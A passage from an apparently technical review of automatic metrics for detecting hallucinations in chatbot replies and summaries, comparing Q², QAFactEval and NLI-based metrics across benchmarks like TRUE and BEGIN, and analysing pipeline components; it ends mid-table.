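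The scores also change much less than the human judgements. When T5 was trained on edited responses instead of the originals, the hallucination rate fell from 55.8% to 23.2%, but Q² (NLI) rose only from 75.2 to 79.5. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² may not work well on partial hallucinations, which mix supported and unsupported content. Q² averages over questions, so supported details offset an invented one. In an earlier analysis that the paper cites, 42.3% of the original Wizard of Wikipedia responses were partial hallucinations and 19.7% were complete ones.

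A second experiment in the paper supports BEGIN's finding about different corpora. It compared T5 models on three corpora, again with 200 human-judged responses per model.

| Test corpus | Training data | Judged hallucinated | Q² (NLI) | Q² (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | same corpus | 48.0% | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | edited responses | 24.2% | 79.7 | 72.9 |
| Topical-Chat | same corpus | 71.4% | 53.2 | 46.2 |
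| Topical-Chat | edited responses | 41.0% | 67.1 | 57.3 |
| CMU-DoG | same corpus | 68.4% | 49.2 | 39.5 |
| CMU-DoG | edited responses | 48.4% | 57.3 | 50.5 |

Within each corpus, both versions of Q² give the higher score to the model that hallucinated less, but scores are not comparable across corpora. Q² (NLI) gives 72.1 to a model with a hallucination rate of 48.0% on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 57.3 to one with a rate of 48.4% on CMU-DoG. A model with a rate of 41.0% on Topical-Chat also scores lower than the Wizard of Wikipedia model, although it hallucinated less. A developer can therefore use Q² to compare two chatbots on the same sources, but a score of 70 does not correspond to a fixed hallucination rate, and a threshold tuned on one corpus may fail on another.

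### Dialogue tests from 2025 and 2026

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct recent test in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They ran Q² (NLI) on BEGIN, excluding its generic responses, and on the dialogue part of HaluEval, whose hallucinated responses were deliberately generated with ChatGPT. They report that Q² does well on some datasets and poorly on others, and that GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, is the most consistent.

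The paper's figures for BEGIN need caution. Q² had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 on CMU-DoG, 0.76 on Topical-Chat and 0.56 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The paper compares these with a random baseline of 0.50, but the random baseline for this measure is the share of responses that belong to the class being detected. Unfaithful responses make up 83%, 82% and 61% of the three sets, so if they are that class, Q² did worse than chance on all three.

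The paper's classification results support the same conclusion. The published precision, recall and label counts allow a rough estimate of how many responses of each type Q² flagged.

| Dataset | Unfaithful responses flagged | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 32% | 56% |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | 50% | 76% |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 61% | 77% |
| HaluEval dialogue | 84% | 54% |

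On all three parts of BEGIN, Q² flagged faithful responses more often than unfaithful ones. A weak metric would flag both at similar rates, so a consistent reversal suggests that the analysis inverted a score or label. The BEGIN researchers found the opposite with the same metric on the same benchmark. Until someone repeats the test, these three results are poor evidence against Q².

The HaluEval result is in the expected direction and seems more reliable. Q² classified 65% of the responses correctly and GPT-4o-mini 74%, in a balanced sample where guessing would give 50%. Q² detected most of the hallucinations but also flagged over half of the faithful responses as hallucinated, the same tendency as in the original test.

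Newer benchmarks increasingly use longer conversations with retrieved documents. In *MTRAG* (2025), the metrics that agreed well with human ratings of faithfulness included one from the RAGAS toolkit that has a language model check an answer's statements against the source. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, had GPT-4o play both the user and the assistant to produce faithful dialogues, then inserted hallucinations into them. Inserted errors are easy to label, but they may differ from the errors that chatbots make by themselves, which are the kind found in BEGIN and the original Q² test.

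The human labels in the older dialogue datasets are also less reliable than they appeared. For *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), three linguistics students rechecked 227 responses from BEGIN, *FaithDial* and two other datasets, one claim at a time. They disagreed with the original label on 60 (26.4%). In 52 of these cases, they found something unverifiable in a response that the dataset had counted as supported. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34 of these responses, and the other 18 contained only opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The sample included extra contradictions and refusals to answer, so the true error rate is probably somewhat different. Still, some of the BEGIN responses that were labelled faithful, and that Q² seemed to reject wrongly, may have contained real errors that the first annotators missed.

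## Summaries, fact-checking and paraphrase

Honovich and colleagues built Q² for dialogue, but the method works on any text that has a source. *TRUE* is the widest test of Q² on other tasks, running 12 metrics on 11 existing datasets. Honovich is also the first author of *TRUE*, so the test isn't fully independent, though Q² doesn't score highest overall.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Faithful | Words in source | Words in text |
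|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | summaries | 671 | 33.2% | 548 | 41 |
| SummEval | summaries | 1,600 | 81.6% | 359 | 63 |
| MNBM | summaries | 2,500 | 10.2% | 383 | 19 |
| QAGS-CNN/DailyMail | summaries | 235 | 48.1% | 318 | 49 |
| QAGS-XSum | summaries | 239 | 48.5% | 351 | 18 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 836 | 33.7% | 23 | 14 |
| Q² data | dialogue | 1,088 | 57.7% | 23 | 16 |
| DialFact | dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% | 26 | 17 |
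| FEVER | fact-checking | 18,209 | 35.1% | 59 | 8 |
| VitaminC | fact-checking | 63,054 | 49.9% | 28 | 13 |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 8,000 | 44.2% | 21 | 21 |

The lengths are averages. MNBM contains the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, and the two QAGS sets contain the summaries that Wang and colleagues collected ratings for. DialFact consists of chat replies that make checkable claims, each with evidence from Wikipedia. For FEVER, people wrote short claims and labelled each as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or impossible to decide. VitaminC uses Wikipedia sentences that an editor has changed, so the old version may support a claim that the new version refutes. PAWS has pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, and some of the pairs are paraphrases.

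The researchers labelled every text as faithful or unfaithful. In the fact-checking data, both refuted and undecidable claims count as unfaithful. In PAWS, only paraphrases count as faithful. This is imprecise, because a sentence that repeats only half of its source is faithful but not a paraphrase. The researchers accept this because non-paraphrases in PAWS usually contradict the original.

The conversion of BEGIN is more awkward. *TRUE* uses an early version of BEGIN, made up of single sentences from Wizard of Wikipedia replies, and counts any sentence the source does not entail as unfaithful. That includes generic replies, although *TRUE*'s own definition exempts small talk.

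Yes-or-no labels also can't show whether a metric scores a serious error lower than a slight one. For this reason, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) keeps *TRUE*'s approach to testing metrics but uses texts with graded levels of error.

### A larger Q² with a looser filter

*TRUE* tests a rebuilt version of Q², not the original. This version uses T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately to write questions, answer them and compare the answers.

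The new version also relaxes the check on generated questions, requiring a token F1 of at least 0.54 instead of an exact match with the candidate answer. This threshold was tuned on separate data. The pair "French fashion company" and "fashion company" fails the original check but now passes, with an F1 of 0.8. Two-word answers that share one word have an F1 of 0.5 and still fail.

The effect of the larger models on Q² is unknown, because *TRUE* reports no smaller version of it for comparison. For end-to-end NLI, replacing T5-Large with T5-11B raised the average AUC from 76.8 to 81.5 (AUC figures here are multiplied by 100). But QG-QA metrics may not need such large models. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a QG-QA metric of the same name after comparing many possible components. In tests reported in *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), this metric used about 1.1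 billion parameters in total and averaged 80.0 on nine of the *TRUE* datasets, compared with 80.7 for the rebuilt Q².

*TRUE* has no counterpart to Q² (F1), so its results don't show whether NLI or token F1 is the better way to compare answers. The word-overlap column in the next table gives the token F1 between the whole text and the whole source, without using any questions.

### Where Q² leads and where it trails

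The table compares Q² with two NLI-based metrics. ANLI is T5-11B fine-tuned on the Adversarial NLI dataset and applied end to end. SummaC splits the source and the text into sentences, takes each text sentence's highest entailment probability against any source sentence, and averages these values.

| Dataset | Q² | ANLI | SummaC | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 87.8 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 76.1 |
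| SummEval | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 61.4 |
| MNBM | 68.7 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 46.2 |
| QAGS-CNN/DailyMail | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 63.8 |
| QAGS-XSum | 70.9 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 51.1 |
| BEGIN | 79.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 86.4 |
| Q² data | 80.9 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| DialFact | 86.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 72.3 |
| PAWS | 89.7 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 51.1 |
| FEVER | 88.4 | 93.2 | (93.2) | 51.8 |
| VitaminC | 81.4 | 88.3 | (97.9) | 61.4 |
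| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | 80.7 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 63.8 |

The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model had trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. Leaving them out favours Q² in the comparison with ANLI, which did not have that training advantage. Over all 11 datasets, Q² averages 81.4 and ANLI 83.1.

Q² and ANLI have similar overall averages, but Q² does better on the three dialogue datasets (an average of 82.2 against 77.7) and ANLI does better on the five summary datasets (82.7 against 77.9). The researchers tested whether the best metric on each dataset was significantly better than the second best. Q² was significantly better on DialFact, PAWS and its own dialogue data, and ANLI was on MNBM, FEVER and VitaminC. Q² also had a small lead on QAGS-CNN/DailyMail, which could be chance because that dataset has only 235 summaries.

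The original Q² paper may have swapped the premise and the hypothesis when it tested end-to-end NLI. *TRUE* uses the source as the premise, and Q² still leads end-to-end NLI by 8.2 points on the same 1,088 responses. Its advantage on this dataset therefore doesn't depend on that possible error.

CTC, a BERT model trained to mark hallucinated words, outperforms Q² on Q²'s own data, with a score of 85.3. Its average over the nine datasets is 79.4, slightly below that of Q². CTC appears only in the appendix because the researchers learned of it after the paper was accepted.

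PAWS suits Q² because many of its errors swap two names. In one pair, the first sentence says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them, and the second reverses their roles. Asked who produced the tracks, a question-answering model should return a different name from each sentence. Token F1 is nearly useless here because it ignores word order, and the paired sentences share about 94% of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. But ROUGE-L, which takes order into account, reaches 82.2 on PAWS, so Q² beats it by much less than it beats token F1.

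Five of the datasets have separate test sets, so the researchers could tune a threshold on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. Leaving out VitaminC, the average accuracy on the other four (FRANK, BEGIN, DialFact and PAWS) was 79.4% for Q², 78.6% for SummaC and 77.3% for ANLI. These averages exclude MNBM and QAGS-XSum, where Q² does worst.

### Why copying wins on BEGIN

BEGIN is the only dataset in the table on which word overlap beats Q², and BERTScore does even better, at 87.9. This is because the chatbots' faithful sentences share many more words with their source than the unfaithful ones do, so a program that only measures copying can separate most of them. The average token F1 with the source is 0.553 for faithful sentences and 0.207 for unfaithful ones. This difference of 0.346 is more than twice that of any other dataset in *TRUE*.

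Counting generic replies as unfaithful widens word overlap's advantage over Q². A reply such as "I don't know about that" shares almost no words with a source, so word overlap gives it a low score, which matches the label. Q² is designed to ignore such statements.

The 79.7 for Q² is thus weak evidence that it misses errors which simpler metrics catch. On the Q² data, where the annotators looked for clear and coherent errors, overlap differs by only 0.104 between faithful and unfaithful responses, and the score for the word-overlap metric falls to 65.9. A chatbot that either copies its source or ignores it is easy to check with a simple metric. For one that paraphrases, the results on the Q² data and DialFact are a better guide.

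### The gap on XSum

Q² does worst on MNBM and QAGS-XSum, the two datasets that contain only XSum summaries. QAGS-XSum can be compared fairly cleanly with QAGS-CNN/DailyMail, because the same researchers collected both with the same instructions. The figures for QAFactEval come from Wu and colleagues, and the rest from *TRUE*.

| Metric | Type | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
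| Q² | QG-QA | 83.5 | 70.9 | −12.6 |
| QuestEval | QG-QA | 64.2 | 56.3 | −7.9 |
| QAFactEval | QG-QA | 83.3 | 76.9 | −6.4 |
| SummaC | NLI | 80.9 | 78.1 | −2.8 |
| ANLI | NLI | 82.1 | 83.8 | +1.7 |
| Word overlap | – | 63.8 | 51.1 | −12.7 |

All three QG-QA metrics lose more than the two NLI metrics. With about 240 summaries in each set, a single AUC in this range has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the smaller changes mean little on their own. The 12.9-point gap between Q² and ANLI on XSum is too large to be due to chance.

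Source length can't explain why Q² does worse on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. XSum articles average 351 words and CNN/DailyMail articles 318, and Q² does well on FRANK, whose articles are much longer. Annotators agreed less on XSum, but noisy labels can't explain the gap either, because ANLI was scored against the same labels and did no worse on XSum.

Q² trails ANLI both on the XSum summaries rated by Wang and colleagues and on those rated by Maynez and colleagues. Wang and colleagues restored the missing opening sentence of the XSum articles before collecting their ratings, while Maynez and colleagues did not, so the missing sentence is not the main cause of the gap.

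Abstractive wording is a more promising explanation. According to *What is this Article about?* (2019), a later paper by the makers of XSum, 36% of the words in the dataset's reference summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. In QAGS-XSum, faithful summaries share only slightly more words with the article than unfaithful ones (a token F1 of 0.082 against 0.080). In MNBM, they share slightly fewer. Q² has to take a question worded like the summary and find its answer in an article that uses different words. If the question-answering model fails to match the two wordings, it may return no answer, and a faithful claim scores 0.

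Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wording by sorting the *TRUE* texts into ten groups by the share of their words absent from the source. QAFactEval, SummaC and an NLI model all did markedly worse as this share rose. But each group mixes datasets, so the most abstractive groups probably contain many XSum summaries, which may be difficult for other reasons too. The NLI-based metrics also declined, which suggests that new wording is a problem for metrics in general and doesn't explain why the QG-QA metrics lose more.

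Extrinsic errors may account for some of that loss. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined several datasets in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* and found that about 70% of errors in XSum summaries were extrinsic, compared with about 50% for CNN/DailyMail. Among summaries whose only error was an invented name or noun phrase, QAFactEval caught 79.1% on CNN/DailyMail but 55.1% on XSum. In theory, the larger share of extrinsic errors in XSum should help a QG-QA metric, since a question about an invented detail has no answer in the source.

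The single-sentence format may explain this. A question about one phrase in a sentence tends to repeat the rest of the sentence, including any invented details. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, examined the questions QAFactEval generated from unfaithful summaries. On XSum, 93.1% of the questions contained an extrinsic error from the summary, compared with 11.1% on CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries have several sentences. If the question-answering model overlooks the error and still gives the expected answer, the unfaithful summary's score rises. The coffee example showed the same risk for Q².

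Short summaries also give the metric few questions to average over. Maynez and colleagues obtained only about 1.5 questions per XSum summary with their own question-based score. Brevity can't be the full explanation, because chatbot replies are just as short and Q² does well on them. The best-supported explanation is that unfamiliar wording lowers the scores of faithful summaries, while errors inside the questions can raise the scores of unfaithful ones. No study has varied one of these factors while holding the other constant.

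### The high score on FRANK

Q² reaches 87.8 on FRANK even though the dataset includes XSum summaries, but mixing these with CNN/DailyMail summaries probably inflates the figure. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports factual errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. A metric that gives all XSum summaries low scores will therefore rank many pairs of summaries correctly without detecting any errors. Tang and colleagues found that metrics tend to score XSum summaries lower, even faithful ones.

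Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, show how large this effect can be by scoring the two parts of FRANK separately. One small model had an AUC of 73.6 on the full dataset but only 59.4 on the CNN/DailyMail part and 51.9, close to guessing, on the XSum part. They don't report separate scores for Q², so its performance on either part is unknown. The two QAGS sets are safer evidence because each contains only one kind of summary.

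Later metrics outperform Q² on summaries. A model that Gekhman and colleagues trained on machine-labelled summaries averages 87.8 on the five summary datasets, about ten points more than Q². *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that, on newer summaries, a metric based on GPT-4o did best in four of six domains, ahead of QAFactEval and trained NLI metrics.

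### Short claims

Q² trails ANLI by 4.8 points on FEVER and 6.9 on VitaminC. One possible reason is that short claims contain too few phrases to ask about. FEVER claims, such as "Ron Weasley is a President," average eight words.

In *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, Huang, Chan and Ji (2023) tested programs that rewrite false claims to match the evidence. Three graduate students judged the rewritten versions of 100 FEVER claims and 40 claims from SciFact, a biomedical dataset. The researchers then used Kendall's τ to measure how well four metrics agreed with the students' judgements of faithfulness.

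| Metric | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| SARI (compares wording) | 0.383 | 0.412 |
| QAFactEval | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| FactCC | 0.225 | −0.076 |
| BARTScore | 0.104 | 0.119 |

The paper argues that QG-QA metrics are less reliable for fact-checking because a one-sentence claim yields too few candidate answers. QAFactEval extracted an average of 1.95 per claim on FEVER, compared with more than ten for a typical summary.

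The count of 1.95 is informative, but the correlations don't support the conclusion drawn from it. The count was measured on FEVER, where QAFactEval nearly ties with the best metric. QAFactEval falls behind on SciFact, but there the paper suggests a different cause, the lack of biomedical training data.

The original test of Q² supports the same conclusion. It used a little over two questions per response, about as many as QAFactEval could generate for a FEVER claim, and Q² still beat end-to-end NLI. Having few questions makes scores coarse and ties more common, but this is also true of short chatbot replies.

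The kind of candidate answer may matter more than how many there are. The study includes the claim that the series *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix, but the evidence describes it as a Netflix original. Q² might generate the question "What won't air on Netflix?" and give the false claim full marks if the question-answering model misses the negation, as in the earlier restaurant example. The correction program in the study also extracts verbs, adjectives and words such as "not" as candidate answers, and its answering model can output "yes" or "no". For this claim, it generated the question "Does Fuller House air on Netflix?"

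Fact-checking also favours NLI models because the two tasks are almost identical. Each claim is a short hypothesis, and the labels supported, refuted and undecidable correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. *TRUE* takes its FEVER examples from a version of the dataset converted to the NLI format. ANLI's lead on these claims is therefore expected, and it is weaker evidence of how well ANLI would do on longer texts that mix several claims.

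### Longer sources

*TRUE* tested the effect of source length by pooling all the datasets except VitaminC, sorting the texts into six groups by the length of the source, and sampling 1,000 texts from each group. Q², ANLI and SummaC all did worse once the source exceeded 200 words, although SummaC's sentence-by-sentence method is meant for long documents. Q² and ANLI still had AUCs above 82.5 for sources of more than 500 words.

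This is more encouraging than the later results on BEGIN, where Q² barely separated faithful from unfaithful responses when the sources were 215 to 271 words long. The difference may come from the larger models in *TRUE*, or from the type of text, since the long sources in *TRUE* are news articles paired with summaries.

The pooling makes both the decline and the good result for the longest sources hard to interpret. Nearly all sources over 200 words belong to summaries, while dialogue, paraphrase and most fact-checking examples have short ones, so a change in source length is also a change in task. Many of the longest sources must come from FRANK, where the mixture of two kinds of summary inflates the AUC. Among the summary datasets, performance doesn't follow length, and Q² has its highest AUC on FRANK, which has the longest articles.

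### Personal statements

The researchers also read 180 examples that at least one of Q², ANLI and SummaC had misclassified. Sixty-two were dialogue responses, and in ten of these a personal statement caused the error. One response begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explains the word "philately". The opening makes no claim about the source, but all the metrics may give the response a lower score because the source doesn't support the opening.

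Those ten cases are about 16% of the 62 errors examined, not of all dialogue responses, and the figure covers three metrics together. In another example, a reply correctly describes a treatment and ends "so I'm going to try that for now". The paper attributes that error only to ANLI and SummaC. Q² is partly protected because its questions concern particular phrases, and the original version drops many questions about the speaker. *TRUE* suggests removing statements that aren't factual before scoring a text, which would also help the NLI metrics.

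Another 21 of the 180 examples contained subtle errors, such as one false detail in an otherwise correct text. Averaging over questions can hide these errors.

### Combining metrics

No metric scored best on every dataset, so the researchers averaged the scores of Q², ANLI and SummaC for each text. This simple ensemble had an average AUC of 86.0, 4.5 points above the best single metric. It scored higher than all three metrics on nine of the 11 datasets. The exceptions were MNBM, where ANLI alone did better, and VitaminC, which SummaC had been trained on.

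| Metrics averaged | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| ANLI alone | 81.5 |
| ANLI and SummaC | 83.8 |
| ANLI and Q² | 84.7 |
| SummaC and Q² | 84.9 |
| All three | 86.0 |

Q² has the lowest average of the three metrics on its own but adds the most to the ensemble, probably because it makes different mistakes from the other two. Adding Q² to the two NLI metrics, SummaC and ANLI, gains 2.2 points, while adding SummaC to the other two gains 1.3 and adding ANLI gains 1.1.

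A simple model gives an idea of how different they are. Suppose two metrics are equally good. Each one's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for both faithful and unfaithful texts, and the two averages are δ apart. Let ρ be the correlation between the two metrics' scores among texts with the same label. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{one}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{average}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right)$$

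where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ρ is 1, the metrics make the same mistakes and averaging gains nothing. The lower ρ is, the more the mistakes cancel out. Putting the average AUCs into these formulas gives a ρ of about 0.65 for ANLI and SummaC, but only 0.45 to 0.5 for Q² with either of them. Real scores aren't normally distributed and the averages cover nine different datasets, so these are rough figures. They do fit the idea that the question-based approach brings partly independent evidence.

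Fabbri and colleagues, working separately, also found that question-based and entailment-based metrics complement each other on summaries, and that a combined metric does better than either.

Most of the ensemble's gains work like a majority vote. *TRUE* counted 25,761 texts that the ensemble classified correctly even though at least one of its members did not. In 85.2% of these cases, only one member was wrong. The researchers read 100 of the texts and found that in 47, the single mistaken metric was close to its threshold, so the other two scores easily outweighed it. In another 36, one metric was far off, but the other two still outweighed it.

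Wu and colleagues timed several metrics on the *TRUE* data and found that QAFactEval took about ten times as long as SummaC, because it has to generate and answer questions for every text. Their own trained metric, a single model with 435 million parameters, ran about 30 times as fast as QAFactEval and averaged 84.8 on the nine datasets, close to the ensemble's 86.0.

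## Which parts of the pipeline cause its errors

Q² scores a response in several small steps, and an error at any step can make the score wrong. An invented example shows how one false word can get through every step. The source from the earlier example says that the fashion company Maison Verel "opened its first American shop in Los Angeles". This time the chatbot replies, "Maison Verel closed its first American shop in Los Angeles."

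| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mark candidate answers | spaCy marks "Maison Verel", "its first American shop" and "Los Angeles". "Closed" is a verb, so no question asks about it. |
| Write questions | The generator reads only the response and writes "Where did Maison Verel close its first American shop?" |
| Filter questions | The response answers this question with "Los Angeles", so Q² keeps it. |
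| Find source answers | A careful model returns "no answer". A careless one returns "Los Angeles". |
| Compare answers | If the model was careless, the two answers are identical and the question scores 1. |
| Average | If the model was careless on two of the three questions, the response scores 0.67. |

The filter can't remove this error because it tests the question against the text that contains the error. The comparison can't catch it either, because Q² gives identical answers a score of 1 without running the NLI model. As in the coffee example, the result depends on whether the question-answering model abstains.

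### What averaging hides

If *k* of a text's *n* questions score 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 1 − *k*/*n*, so a summary with one false detail among ten questions scores 0.9. At the threshold of 0.5 that Honovich and colleagues used, a single zero flags a text only if it has one or two questions. Chat replies have a little over two questions on average, so averaging does less harm there than with summaries.

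Taking the minimum instead of the average would fit the strict definition of faithfulness better, since one unsupported detail makes a text unfaithful. The cost is false alarms. If each question about a faithful text wrongly scores 0 with probability ε, independently of the others, the minimum rejects the text with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

In the original dialogue test, about 10% of the questions about MemNet's faithful responses and 15% of those about dodecaDialogue's got no answer from the source and so scored 0. The table applies these two rates to texts of different lengths.

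| Questions per text | Faithful texts rejected if ε = 10% | Faithful texts rejected if ε = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 28% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% |

Real mistakes probably cluster in awkwardly worded texts, which would lower these figures. Even so, the minimum looks unusable for a ten-question summary unless the components become much more reliable.

Taking the minimum can do more good than harm with a different kind of score. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores each sentence by how much its probability under a language model depends on the source. Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence instead of the mean raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.814 on the RAGTruth benchmark and from 0.608 to 0.697 on TofuEval. The difference on RAGBench was not significant. These scores are continuous, so a developer can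 set a threshold that tolerates a slightly weak sentence. This is harder to do with Q² because it often gives a question exactly 0.

The geometric mean is a compromise, used by the detector HallDetect in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026). HallDetect splits a text into claims and runs an NLI model on each claim with up to 31 passages of the source. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability. Low-scoring claims lower the geometric mean more than they would an ordinary average, and HallDetect flags the whole text if any claim scores 0 or less. Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that faithfulness is more like a conjunction than an average, and they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors. In Q², a geometric mean would behave almost like the minimum,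 because a single zero makes the product zero.

The formula 1 − *k*/*n* also assumes that a false detail affects only one question. In the shop example, all three questions might contain the word "close". If a model abstained on all three, the response would score 0 because of one wrong verb. Errors copied into the questions can therefore offset the effect of averaging, though they make it harder to see which detail is wrong.

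### Which components matter most

Fabbri and colleagues, who developed QAFactEval as an improvement on an earlier QG-QA metric, QuestEval, ran the most thorough test of the components. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines two kinds of questions. Questions about the summary are answered from the source to test whether the summary is faithful, as in QAGS, and questions about the source are answered from the summary to test whether it covers the important points. The score is the harmonic mean of the two parts.

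QuestEval's questions about the source make it a better measure of overall quality but a worse measure of faithfulness. On the SummEval summaries, the full metric had a correlation of 42.0 with human ratings of consistency. The correlation was 43.7 when all questions about the source counted equally, and 46.5 with only the questions about the summary. On QAGS-XSum, the corresponding correlations were 29.0, 30.4 and 32.7.

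Fabbri and colleagues searched for the best combination of components, then varied one component at a time. They measured balanced accuracy on SummaC, a benchmark that combines six sets of labelled summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing gives 50%.

| Component | Change from the best version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
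| – | none | 77.5 |
| Candidate answers | names only, instead of noun phrases | 66.4 |
| Question generator | T5-base trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Question generator | BART-large trained on SQuAD | 74.3 |
| Question answering | weakest of the five models tested | 75.7 |
| Comparison | exact match | 68.4 |
| Comparison | token F1 | 71.7 |
| Comparison | none: any source answer scores 1 | 73.3 |
| Unanswerable questions | no automatic score of 0 | 72.1 |
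| Question filter | removed | 73.8 |
| Last two changes together | – | 67.4 |

The researchers chose the best version on the same validation data, which could inflate its validation score, but it scored 77.8 on the separate test set. Each figure in the table comes from a fifth of the validation data, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

Using only names as answer candidates works badly because a summary contains only about three of them, while the other methods find more than ten candidates. Q² avoids this problem by using both names and noun phrases. Its question generator is more worrying because it is a T5-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD, like the one that lowered QAFactEval's performance by 10.5 points.

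The best generator, a version of BART-large trained to turn statements into questions, writes longer questions that stay closer to the summary's wording. They average about 17 tokens, compared with about 10 for the other generators, and about 20% of their words don't appear in the summary. For T5-base that share is about 47%, and the model sometimes invents details.

An example in the paper shows why a longer question can help. The summary says that Paul Merson is unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England football squad. BART-large generated the clumsy question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the source answer, "Townsend's call-up", received full marks. Another generator produced the fluent question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", but the source answer was "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30.

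In the comparison, token F1, which measures shared words, did slightly worse than a version that gave 1 to every question with a source answer, whatever that answer was. Most of the useful signal evidently comes from whether the source can answer the question at all. In the original Q² data, unanswerable questions also accounted for much of the gap between faithful and unfaithful responses.

QAFactEval's best method of comparing answers is LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of answers. But an earlier version of LERC, built on a smaller language model, scored 71.8, about the same as token F1. A learned comparison therefore helps only if its underlying model is good enough. Fabbri and colleagues did not test NLI as a way to compare answers, so their results don't show how Q² (NLI) would rank.

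Giving unanswerable questions a score of 0 prevents some false matches, such as "Los Angeles" in the shop example, but it also penalizes some faithful summaries. One such summary says that a band will perform two shows, but the model wrongly classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable. If forced to answer, it would have output "Twisted Sister", for a score of 0.80 instead of 0.

The question-answering model had little effect, but Fabbri and colleagues varied only the model that finds the answers. They always used Electra-large to decide whether a question had an answer. Their result shows that finding the right span is not what limits performance, but they didn't test whether a weak model would be good enough at deciding when to abstain. Q² uses a single model for both tasks.

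QAFactEval scores 77.8 on the test set, compared with 68.2 for QuestEval and 75.7 for the best NLI metric. Part of the gain over QuestEval probably comes from dropping the questions about the source. The results of Scialom and colleagues had already shown that these questions weaken a measure of faithfulness.

### How robust QAGS and Q² are

These large effects seem to conflict with two earlier papers. Wang and colleagues described QAGS as robust to the quality of its models, and Honovich and colleagues said the same of Q². The table shows how QAGS's correlation with human judgements changed in the tests on which Wang and colleagues based their claim.

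| Version of QAGS | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Weaker question-answering model | 55.2 | 20.7 |
| Stronger question-answering model | 51.4 | 18.1 |
| Weaker question generator | 50.1 | 19.9 |
| Weakest question generator | 47.9 | 16.4 |
| Question generator trained on Wikipedia instead of news | 51.5 | 15.3 |
| Exact match instead of token F1 | 46.0 | 18.1 |
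| 50 questions instead of 20 | 57.9 | 17.7 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the question-answering model makes little difference, while the question generator and the comparison matter more, which largely agrees with the results of Fabbri and colleagues. With 235 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 54.5 runs from about 45 to 63, so only the largest changes are worth interpreting. On XSum, every version correlates so weakly that a decline would be hard to detect. QAGS stayed ahead of the word-overlap metrics after every change, so it is robust in this modest sense.

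Wang and colleagues also read 400 questions from the XSum summaries together with their answers, and found the following problems:

- The model gave a wrong answer from the article to 32.5% of the questions, but from the summary to only 1.75%.
- 8.75% of the questions made no sense, and another 3% had no answer in the summary.
- 8.25% were well formed but had no answer in the article, usually because the question contained a hallucinated detail.
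- Both answers were right in 8% of cases, but token F1 missed the match because the wording differed.

In one example, the question was where researchers had found mummified birds. The summary's answer was "ancient Egypt" and the article's was "six separate catacombs", so two correct answers scored 0.

Answering questions from the article is the step that fails most often, yet a better question-answering model doesn't improve the metric. One explanation is that the tested models struggle with the same questions, since a model that scores higher on SQuAD may not answer machine-written questions about news any better. Wrong answers also lower the scores of both faithful and unfaithful texts, which adds noise but may leave the ranking roughly intact.

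Honovich and colleagues replaced Q²'s question generator with T5-small and, separately, its question-answering model with ALBERT-base. The system-level correlation hardly changed: it was 0.980 originally, 0.972 with T5-small and 0.980 with ALBERT-base. As explained earlier, this test with five simulated systems is too easy to reveal much, so the scores of the annotated responses are more informative. The last row of the table comes from another test, in which Q² generated one question per candidate answer instead of choosing from five.

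| Version of Q² (NLI) | dodecaDialogue, unfaithful | dodecaDialogue, faithful | Gap | MemNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
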